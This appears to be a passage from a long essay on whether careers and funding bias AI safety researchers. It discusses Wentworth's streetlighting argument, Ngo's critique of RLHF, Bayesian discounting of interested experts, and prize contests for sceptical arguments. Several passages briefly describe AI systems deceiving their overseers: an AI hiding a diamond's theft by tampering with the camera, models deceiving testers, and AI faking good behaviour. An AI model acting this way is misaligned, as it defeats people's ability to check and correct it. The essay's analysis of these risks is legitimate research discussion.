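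Wentworth's main explanation doesn't require anyone to reason badly. In his example, two graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob gets small, tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any problem that matters, but funders can easily see results and can hardly measure their effect on human survival.

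This kind of selection could be very strong. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between easy and hard problems. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems have enough results to continue, but only 20% of those on hard ones do. After two years, 32 people are still working on easy problems and two on hard ones. That puts 94% of the remaining researchers on easy problems, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

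Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. A reviewer who gave his post a low score about a year later thought they often were. In the reviewer's view, much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people sensibly choosing problems they can solve, and Alice would do little good by staying where she was.

Wentworth applies the same idea to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Paul's view can be read as leaving a little room for racing, so Sam makes it the company's official view, and his staff end up with a version even more permissive of racing than Paul's own. Even if both experts are completely honest, Sam has chosen between them the way lawyers choose an expert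 witness, by looking for one who already agrees with them.

### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who has just started on the same problem as Alice.

Suppose an AI guards a diamond and its owners watch through a camera. If the AI puts a photograph in front of the lens, the diamond can disappear while everything looks fine. Carol realises that this sort of tampering defeats the usual engineering method of noticing a fault, fixing it and trying again. People can't notice the fault or check whether a repair worked, and they can't train the system on feedback that it controls. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem.

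Within seconds Carol realizes she has no idea where to start, and she turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this "flinching away", and he thinks she comes up with reasons for it afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem manageable and say that the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help with the next few AI systems, which can then solve the hard part themselves. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier problem has much to do with superintelligence, because her friends act as though her work is useful.

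The flinch may be an ordinary human habit rather than a result of Carol's career. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game, Baba Is You, in one attempt. They apparently made convenient assumptions very reliably, although nobody's salary depended on the game. In that case, Carol's career would matter afterwards, when colleagues and funders reward the easier work and give her no reason to return to the harder work.

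Some readers doubted that researchers flinch at all. One said that people in the field gain status by pointing out an important new difficulty, such as sensor tampering, or finding a new argument that the problem is hard. This reader thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that made sense as a way to tackle the big problem. The reader added that if the work obviously couldn't help, these researchers would want to know, and Wentworth ought to be able to convince them.

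Another reader answered that flinching "absolutely" happens. This reader recalled that five years earlier, people more or less admitted that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and try to get it funded as vaguely related to AI safety. This was the closest anyone in the argument came to evidence that the need to earn a living influences which research people do, but it is one person's memory of unnamed people.

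Wentworth makes his theory hard to refute, because on his terms nobody can tell a good reason for doing easier work from a bad one. He says that someone who flinches from harder work can always find a new excuse. He asked researchers who thought their work was useful to argue about that elsewhere, and apologised for being unfair to them.

One participant in the discussion made a claim that is easier to test. This person said that researchers, when told why their approach couldn't work, usually accepted the criticism but said the research was valuable anyway, as part of a bigger solution or a step towards something better. If this is typical, these researchers are mainly defending the belief that their own work is worth doing, rather than an opinion about AI.

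An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised as a rare exception, shared some of his worries but called his blanket dismissal unfair. Demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving may influence governments far more than long theoretical essays do, and theory may produce results too late or not at all. Another theorist made a more modest complaint than Wentworth's, and one that is much easier to defend. This theorist agreed that the mainstream work was valuable, but thought an extra researcher would add more in theory because so few people do it.

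### Serious enough to fund, easy enough to publish

Guzey thinks careers make people treat a problem as bigger than it is. If he is right, AI safety researchers should calm down and many of them should leave. Wentworth instead thinks careers make people treat the problem as easier than it is, which would mean researchers should worry more about whether their methods will work.

Both pressures could act on the same person. A career in AI safety would be most comfortable if the danger were serious enough to attract money and the work easy enough to produce a paper every year. A researcher might therefore overestimate both the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts and how much her own project reduces that chance. These errors would partly cancel out in a survey that asked only how likely the catastrophe was.

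A better survey would ask researchers how likely a catastrophe would be if the whole field closed tomorrow, and how much their own project would reduce the chance if it succeeded. Guzey's argument implies that researchers will overestimate the danger, and Wentworth's that they will overestimate the effect of their own work. Nobody knows the true values, but outsiders with the same technical knowledge could answer the same questions about the same projects for comparison.

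### How safety work built better products

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts more blame on incentives in his history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but then did a great deal to advance capabilities.

Ngo thinks the researchers went wrong partly because of how they justified their projects. Showing that a project helps requires comparing the world with what it would have been like without the project. Nobody can observe that other world, so a researcher can imagine whichever version makes her project look good. Colleagues could have challenged these justifications, but Ngo says they were too afraid of criticising powerful people, much as Cremer and Kemp's contacts had been.

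Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI meant it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Ngo says the next step more or less never came. But the method made models much more pleasant to use. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

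Some alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano has argued that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT's success, and that developers could have got a similar effect by training it to imitate good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing the test with the small model. Another researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model on the judges' preferences, so the test probably exaggerates the improvement. Even so, it is hard to believe that RLHF did little for ChatGPT.

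Ngo also criticises the argument that speeding AI up now makes it safer later. According to this argument, if researchers hold back while computers keep improving, somebody will eventually use all the spare computing power at once, and the sudden jump will be more dangerous than steady progress. Ngo noticed that people used the same reasoning to defend speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness. Each time they assumed that something else would slow AI down, but together their arguments covered nearly everything that could.

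He includes himself in the criticism. He writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once voted down a post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, he says that he later accepted an offer from an organisation called Resolution without thinking carefully enough about how joining might be bad. He had often written about how incentives skew people's thinking, but he failed to allow for that when he made this decision.

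Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on supervising highly capable AI, replied at length. He agreed that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms and treated the benefits as close to zero. Today's models could do a lot of damage, and Marks thinks they mostly don't because they refrain, with some help from safeguards. He also expects any real progress on alignment to make AI more profitable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. If so, the profits from RLHF don't show that its inventors were fooling themselves.

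Marks's reply is also relevant to Wentworth's complaint. He thinks useful results help researchers find out which ideas are real, and that people who judge research by argument alone are likely to fall for intellectual fads. Someone who skips the simple methods won't know whether a complicated one adds anything. Working on easier problems at least lets researchers tell whether they have succeeded.

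Marks conceded that he publishes less of his work than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. This is good evidence that a company's interests can affect which safety research reaches outsiders, because Marks was defending the company's kind of work.

Ngo replied that nobody can reliably tell what would have happened without this research, and that much of what has gone well was luck. He cares more about whether people deceived themselves. Another reader answered that the size of the harm still matters if he wants to discredit the whole approach. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had welcomed an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF, because the researchers had predicted that the method would fail under pressure and had measured how much. This surprised Ngo and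 moved him a little towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky had no job at OpenAI to protect, so at least some of the early enthusiasm can be explained without career incentives.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a small research group in Prague, described an incentive that applies even to people who see the danger clearly. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them work things out in writing. They thought publishing these ideas would speed up AI, so they didn't publish them and worked on theory instead. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit thinks the group would probably have become bigger and more famous if it had pursued the ideas, though this is another counterfactual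 claim that nobody can test.

Other critics doubt that the safety community could have done much differently. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) reviews the political fights inside OpenAI and finds that people who cared about safety lost most of them. If they had so little power, better reasoning might have kept them from being complicit without changing how fast companies built AI.

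### Whether the easier work is paying off

If Wentworth is right, years of easy work should have left the hard problem almost untouched, but some researchers now think the opposite. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment.

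*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is less optimistic. It compares the years of human work that went into earlier technologies and rates AI safety as harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its author has become less worried over the past five years or so, partly because of progress in aligning language models, but guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done and may not be finished in time.

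These opinions count somewhat against Wentworth, since much of the progress came from experiments on existing models. Garriga-Alonso's decision counts against Guzey too, because someone who needed the problem to remain unsolved wouldn't have resigned because they thought it was nearly solved. But Wentworth could say that he predicted this sort of optimism. His hard problems concern systems capable enough to deceive the people checking them, and METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because those models couldn't do that much damage. Success with them is weak evidence about what will happen once models can do more.

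### Warnings that attract builders

Guzey claims that attention to a danger helps bring it about, which could be true even if every AI safety researcher were unbiased. His evidence is Altman's remark about Yudkowsky. In Guzey's paraphrase, Yudkowsky drew everyone's attention to AI, inspired Altman to start OpenAI and helped Demis Hassabis raise money for DeepMind very early on.

The claim about DeepMind has some support. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, who told Sebastian Mallaby for his book *The Infinity Machine* that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to him. However, one of Thiel's partners did more than Thiel to bring about the investment.

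Altman's emails show how warnings about AI can lead people to build it, even though they are meant to deter them. When he proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. An ambitious person who hears that AI could destroy the world may decide it would be safest under their own control. Guzey reasoned in much the same way in 2023, when he thought he had to join OpenAI.

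Altman isn't a neutral witness, since as head of OpenAI he benefits if one of his best-known critics shares the responsibility for AGI. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A reader of Ngo's history pointed out that Google, Facebook and the universities would have kept developing AI without any warnings, though more slowly and perhaps under leaders who had never thought about the risk. LeCun, who ran Meta's research, thought the danger was negligible, yet by July 2024 Meta's best model was only one point behind Anthropic's on an index of AI capabilities, as *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* notes. But Meta was also responding to ChatGPT, so its progress can't show how fast AI would have developed if nobody had been afraid of it.

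Warnings about a dangerous technology have helped start work on it before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and the letter he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign helped start the American bomb programme. Szilard's living didn't depend on the threat, and his fear was reasonable given what he knew.

Attention can make a danger worse only if people create that danger. Millions of people read about the asteroid 2024 YR4, and this had no effect on its path. For AI and engineered pandemics, the claim that attention adds to the danger deserves to be taken seriously, as a reason to be careful about whom to warn and what to tell them.

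### What else these people could have done

Guzey complains that talented people who work on existential risk could be curing diseases, doing physics or making art instead. How strong this objection is depends on how large the risk is, how much of it they can remove, and what they would otherwise have done.

If 3,000 people work on AI risk for ten years, and each could have saved 100 lives a year doing something else, together they give up the chance to save 3 million people. The assumption of 100 lives a year is generous to Guzey. To save that many, an engineer would have to give $500,000 a year to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000.

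Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody works on safety, and *r* the share of that risk their work removes. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the work saves *p* × *r* × 8 billion lives on average, which is more than 3 million if *p* × *r* is above 0.0375%.

| Chance of extinction without the work | Share of the risk the work must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Impossible, even if it removes all of it |
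| 0.38% (the median superforecaster's figure for AI) | About 10% |
| 5% | 0.75% |
| 20% | About 0.2% |

If the risk is below about 1 in 2,700, Guzey is right however good the researchers are, but above that he has to show that they achieve very little. Someone who thinks cures, physics and art together are worth ten times as much as the example allows can multiply the shares in the table by ten. If the risk is 5%, the field would then have to remove 7.5% of it. Dalrymple's change of mind has a similar effect, because if the risk falls from 45% to 6.5%, the work has to remove about seven times as large a share of it.

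Nobody has a good estimate of *r*, and it could be negative. If Ngo is right that safety researchers sped up AI, and if that made a catastrophe more likely, their work may have increased the expected number of deaths. Guzey's complaint would then hold even at a risk of 20%. It would also hold for many individual researchers if Wentworth is right, because a field can be worth funding even when most of its members work on the wrong problems, though neither possibility would make the danger smaller.

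The loss to other fields also depends on what safety researchers would otherwise have done. Many have machine-learning skills, and some would have taken jobs building more capable AI rather than curing diseases. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when OpenAI had about 400 employees, estimated that there were 300 full-time technical safety researchers and 100,000 or more machine-learning researchers. By those figures, about one machine-learning researcher in 300 was working on safety, though the field has grown since.

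## What an interested expert's word is worth

Most listeners have to take somebody's word for how large an existential risk is. Even if careers do distort beliefs, and everyone who studies the risk from AI is more frightened than they would be in another job, nothing follows about AI itself. A burglar-alarm salesman may believe in burglars because he needs to sell alarms, but that has no bearing on whether someone is breaking into a house.

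### Explaining a belief without refuting it

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. In 1941 the novelist C. S. Lewis described a common form of it, which he called Bulverism after its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

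He was thinking partly of followers of Freud and Marx. FEE, an American free-market foundation, recounts his example of a Freudian who says that people admire Elizabeth I because they all have a mother-complex. In the same way, a critic can say that safety researchers believe in the danger because they need their salaries, and a safety researcher can say that the critic can't bear to think about dying, without either of them saying anything about AI. Guzey's essay comes close to Bulverism, because far more of it is about why people like Yudkowsky would go on believing in the risk than about whether the risk is small.

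C. S. Lewis gave the example of a man who thinks he has a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to go through his accounts rather than study his character. His wishes matter only if his arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But suppose the man wants to borrow money from a friend, tells her he has plenty in the bank, and won't show her the statements. She has only his word, so it matters how badly he wants the loan. Most people are in her position when they hear that AI might end humanity. They can't assess the technical case, so they treat the expert's opinion as evidence, and its strength depends partly on why the expert gives it.

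### One alarm from two kinds of expert

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 possible threats are real, so a listener who hasn't yet heard from an expert should give each threat a 10% chance of being real. A disinterested expert, who gains nothing either way, sounds the alarm about 80% of the real threats and 20% of the others. That makes 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so about 31% of her alarms are about real threats. An interested expert, whose career depends on threats, sounds the alarm about 98% of the real threats and 80% of the others. That makes 98 correct alarms and 720 false ones, so only 12% of his alarms are about real threats.

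| Expert | Alarm if the threat is real | Alarm if it is not | Chance it is real after an alarm | Chance it is real after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Interested | 98% | 80% | 12% | 1% |
| Sounds the alarm regardless | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never reassures |

An alarm from the expert in the last row leaves the listener at 10%, where she began. It should lower her estimate only if the expert were more likely to sound it about a harmless thing than a dangerous one, and a career that rewards alarm gives nobody a reason to do that. So even if Guzey were completely right about careers, the listener should believe what she would have believed if the whole profession had kept quiet.

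People can easily get this wrong when they discover the bias late. A listener who thought the interested expert was disinterested will have raised her estimate from 10% to 31%. When she learns how he earns his living, she should lower it to 12%. This only removes an increase she should never have made, but because her estimate has fallen by more than half, it can feel like learning that the threat is probably imaginary.

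The last column of the table shows why statements against interest count for more. The interested expert reassures people about only 182 of the 1,000 threats, and two of those are real. After his reassurance, the chance that a threat is real is about 1%, compared with about 3% after the disinterested expert's. The astronomers' all-clear for the asteroid 2024 YR4 was a mild example of a statement against interest.

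A listener seldom knows which kind of expert she is hearing. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, an alarm should put her estimate that the threat is real at about 17%. It should also raise her estimate that the expert is interested from 50% to 76%, because interested experts sound far more alarms. If she had started out 90% sure that the threat was real, the same alarm should raise her estimate that the expert is interested only to 57%.

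People who already doubt that AI is dangerous have some reason to think that alarmed experts are biased, and people who already fear it have less reason to think so. Both groups are reasoning correctly. But a doubter makes a mistake if she then treats the experts' bias as further evidence that AI is safe, because her doubts are what made them seem so biased.

### What a speaker leaves out

These sums treat an expert's opinion as a yes or no, but experts usually give reasons, and an interested expert can mislead people with reasons that are all true. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines two sealed boxes at an auction, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B, such as a blue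 stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out every sign that favours box A.

He would have written the same last line wherever the diamond was, so it is evidence only of who bid more. A merely curious person would have listed all the signs first and then worked out a probability, so her last line would have depended on what was in the boxes.

A reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, points out that every conclusion comes from some process, and asks how good that process was. This question helps in assessing people who feared AI before they worked on it. If thought experiments frightened them as students, as Guzey says, their salaries didn't produce their conclusion. A listener then needs to know how often frightening thought experiments identify real dangers, which she can't learn from anyone's salary.

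Yudkowsky followed this a day later with *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, which shows how much the strength of reported evidence depends on how the speaker chose what to report. In its example, a coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

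If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 89%. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

An interested expert falls somewhere between these two. Suppose the speaker sees ten flips and wants you to think the coin favours heads, so he reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. He can do this almost every time if the coin favours heads, but also about 70% of the time if it favours tails. His report should therefore raise your confidence that the coin favours heads from 50% to only 59%.

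The same thing can happen with experiments on AI. A researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers three times may have run three tests or three thousand. A listener who can't judge the experiments can still ask how many there were and whether the researcher chose them in advance.

Yudkowsky also warned readers not to use this idea to dismiss every argument they dislike. The blue stamp is still evidence, whoever points it out. Someone who has followed a debate for years already knows the best points on her own side, so she has no reason to suspect an opponent of hiding others.

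A biased advocate's case should count against his position if it is weak, because when somebody with every reason to make a strong case can't, there probably isn't one to make. In a discussion with readers under the essay, Yudkowsky thought that a listener's confidence should rise with each new point the clever arguer makes, then drop suddenly when he finishes, because she now knows that he has nothing more.

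A critic could say this about AI safety, which has had more than twenty years and a lot of money to find a convincing argument. But the critic would have to examine the arguments and show that they are weak, which is what C. S. Lewis wanted people to do. The critic would also have to show that a real danger would have produced better evidence by now, which is doubtful when the danger comes from systems nobody has built.

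Guzey singles out Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky has an obvious interest in persuading people not to dismiss alarmed experts too quickly. That interest doesn't affect the coin example, because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

He explained why in a third essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, in December 2007. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments will tend to believe it. Their belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, but it adds little for a listener who has already seen and understood them. Similarly, if a sprinkler sometimes runs at night and makes the pavement slippery, someone who can't see the sprinkler should think a slippery pavement more likely after dark, but someone who can see it running learns nothing more from the time of day.

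An interested expert's word is still of some use. A good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and after thirty years of experience she may judge one of its steps in a way she can't fully explain. Yudkowsky accepted both points and concluded that nobody can do without authority altogether.

### Counting witnesses

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks in *Experts* (2001) how a novice who can't assess the arguments at all could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests looking at how the two argue, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications, any interests that might sway them, and how often they have been right before.

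He thinks a novice with no other information should trust an expert with no known bias over one with a clear bias. He cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is therefore weak evidence, since such studies rarely reach an unfavourable one.

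Goldman is more sceptical about counting how many experts agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond what the guru has already said. More generally, Goldman uses Bayes' rule to prove that a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Even if she adopts only 40% of his opinions, her agreement adds no evidence if she is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones.

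When experts share an interest but reach their views independently, each one's alarm adds a little evidence. By the figures in the table, it would take alarm from seven such experts to provide as much evidence as alarm from one disinterested expert.

The listener usually can't tell whether an interest has affected a field. If five experts were certainly disinterested and judged the threat separately, five alarms would raise her estimate from 10% to 99%. But if there is an even chance that funding has biased the whole field, so that either all five behave like the interested expert or none do, five alarms raise it only to 29%, slightly less than one alarm from someone she knew to be disinterested. The 59 worried guests at the existential-security summit are therefore much weaker evidence than 59 strangers would be, even if none of them copied anyone.

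Goldman worries most about this kind of bias because a novice can hardly detect it. Researchers in a field that competes for money may get into the habit of overstating their findings to outsiders, and the colleagues who grant their qualifications and praise their work then have the same habit.

Courts deal with interested witnesses by letting each side call its own. Yudkowsky thinks that when a question has only two possible answers, two clever people arguing opposite sides are almost as useful as one person who is curious about the truth. The question of how AI will turn out has more than two possible answers, and hardly anyone is paid to argue that it will be fairly ordinary.

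### The same discount for people who build AI

Interest can also make an expert too reassuring. The science journalist Cornelia Dean describes nuclear engineers who risked putting themselves out of business if they expressed any doubt about nuclear power. She doesn't think they lied, or that nuclear power is too dangerous to use. She also says that men with prostate cancer often find that surgeons recommend an operation and radiologists recommend radiation. A patient learns little from either recommendation, but if a surgeon recommends radiation, he should probably take that advice seriously.

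People who make money by building AI have the same problem as the nuclear engineers. Suppose, reversing the earlier figures, that an AI executive reassures the public about 98% of harmless threats and 80% of real ones. His reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that a threat is real from 10% to about 8%. A warning from him should raise it to about 53%, because he rarely warns about harmless threats.

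When Andreessen demanded that the statements of paid "doomers" be "processed appropriately", he was asking for half of this calculation. A listener who hears an alarm from the interested safety researcher and reassurance from the executive should find that the two cancel out exactly, leaving her estimate at 10%. If she discounts only the researcher, she ends up at about 3%, and if she discounts only the executive, at about 27%. Her choice of whose motives to question could therefore make a real threat look negligible or a doubtful one look pressing.

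To apply the rule, she has to know which way each person's interests point. Evan Hubinger's warning just before Anthropic's flotation seems to go against his interests, but the company's share price also benefits from the belief that AI is extremely powerful. His statement that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control could hardly have helped to sell shares, so it deserves more weight than his estimate of the odds of extinction.

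### When checking is out of reach

Telling people to look at the arguments may be useless if they can't follow them. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. If so, teaching her about likelihood ratios only gives her more numbers to guess. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* describes the problem from a legislator's side: a society that depends on experts needs to trust them a good deal.

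Goldman doesn't think the trust has to be completely blind. A novice who can't judge either expert's evidence may still notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. This sign is fragile, because a well-coached witness can sound quick and confident without knowing much. It also works only if someone argues the other side. An argument can look irrefutable when hardly anyone stands to gain by refuting it, and one of the LessWrong writers complained that this is the case in AI safety.

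Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that she knows something they don't.

This method works for forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but not for forecasts of extinction. Using short-term accuracy to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust has also been disappointing so far. In the 2022 tournament, the best short-term forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the worst, so following them would not have helped a listener settle the question.

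Judging one person's record is hard too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, a sudden jump from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI, because the case for it had large gaps. After readers objected to another part of the post, on Yudkowsky's use of certain theoretical arguments, its author wrote that he would add caveats to that part or leave it out. If people who know the field disagree about how to assess Yudkowsky's early work, a novice has no settled assessment to rely on.

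A listener who can't check the expert's claims will therefore stay close to her initial estimate of the risk. If she starts at 10%, an interested expert's alarm raises her estimate to 12%, and either figure is high enough to justify many precautions. If she starts at one in a million, even a disinterested expert's alarm raises it only to about four in a million, which most people would ignore. In both cases, her initial estimate matters more than who pays the expert.

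## Arrangements that make it easier to change one's mind

If an expert's income, reputation and friendships all depend on one conclusion, he and his funders can make some of them depend on it less, whereas listeners can only discount what he says.

### Money with no conclusion attached

Yudkowsky received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that didn't come through MIRI, according to his comments in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, a forum's collection of his comments. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him some savings after years of low pay, so that he would "feel freer to speak my mind or change my mind". In the forum's argument about MIRI's pay, a commenter had suggested that a donor was behind his $600,000 salary and wanted him to be rich enough to announce that AI risk wasn't a big deal and shut MIRI down without getting into financial trouble. After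 Yudkowsky's explanation, the commenter added a correction that the gift was separate from the salary.

Yudkowsky keeps the gift whatever he concludes, which could make it easier for him to change his mind. Suppose a researcher will earn $2 million over the next ten years if she keeps her job, but only $500,000 if she gives up the belief her job depends on. If she is given $1 million either way, she chooses between $3 million and $1.5 million. Changing her mind still costs her $1.5 million, but it halves her money once instead of twice. Economists often assume that each halving of someone's money hurts about equally, and on that assumption the gift makes the loss hurt about half as much.

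The commenter estimated Yudkowsky's gift at about $1 million and doubted that this was the best use of the money. Another reader said that anyone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky should spend the extra money on reducing the danger, and should tell the donor so. This objection shows that the more strongly someone believes in a danger, the harder it is to justify keeping money meant to let them stop believing in it.

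Yarrow Bouchard asked why, if a comfortable sum frees people from financial incentives, everyone still thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk have them. Someone replied that the donor only meant to weaken the incentive. Savings also can't replace friends or a reputation. One reader observed that some people see Yudkowsky almost as a prophet, and he would lose that standing if he announced that the danger was small, however much cryptocurrency he owned.

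Nobody can tell yet whether the gift made Yudkowsky freer to change his mind. He is still alarmed, as one would expect if the money had failed to free him, but also if he was free all along and saw no reason to change his mind. Doing the same for 3,000 researchers would cost $3 billion, about twice Weiss-Blatt's higher total for the whole field. It would be cheaper for a funder to promise a year's pay to anyone who resigns because they no longer believe in their project, but people who were about to leave anyway would then have a reason to claim doubts.

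### Prizes for disagreement

In September 2022, the Future Fund, the FTX charity whose collapse later cut off many AI safety grants, launched a contest with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI (Daily Nous, *Change Their Minds, Win Money*, 2022). The fund said it wanted to know quickly if "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", because the answer would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

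The fund published the beliefs it wanted people to challenge. It estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose much of its potential. Anyone whose analysis moved that figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

These thresholds made it easier to win by arguing that the danger was smaller than by arguing that it was greater. Moving a reader from 15% down to 7% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against the danger, while moving them up to 35% takes a ratio of about 3.1 in favour of it. For the largest prize, the ratios are about 6 and 17. An unbiased reader who starts at 15% and stops on reaching either 7% or 35% should end at 7% about five times in seven, because their final estimates should average 15%. A funder that ran many such contests and usually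 came out more alarmed would have reason to suspect that it was reading the essays with a bias.

The organisers acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. So they arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters to read many of the entries. If the panel thought an essay deserved one of the biggest prizes but the fund had refused it, the author would get at least $200,000.

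The contest never tested any of this. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, whose probabilities the contest had used, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Some people had already published their entries. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* among them.

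Open Philanthropy took up the idea in 2023 with much less money, offering $225,000 for six essays. Its anonymous judges came from its global health and longtermist teams. According to the contest announcement, the judges began with estimates between about 5% and 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries and awarded both first prizes, of $50,000 each, to sceptical essays. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors in financial markets did not expect advanced AI, whether safe or deadly, within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expected to be rich or dead soon would save less, which would raise interest rates. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in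 which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its training to behave well.

David Wheaton won $37,500 from Open Philanthropy for arguing that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of learning by default to fake good behaviour while pursuing other goals. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that it is probably safe to train AI to imitate people. At least four of the six winning essays leaned towards reassurance, and the other two were about methods of estimating the risk. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

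This is good evidence that a sceptic could get money from the field's largest funder, but not that the funder changed its mind. Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy set no thresholds, and its judges rewarded some essays for clear arguments even though they rejected the conclusions. Even the Forecasting Research Institute was not a complete outsider, because Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for its later work.

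A prize is also a poor substitute for a salary. The $225,000 in prizes works out to about $1,700 for each of the 135 entries, so the contest mostly suited people who already had an argument to write up and another source of income. People can make a career of worrying about AI, but someone who spends years arguing that the worry is mistaken may win a single $50,000 prize.

### Hiring a sceptic

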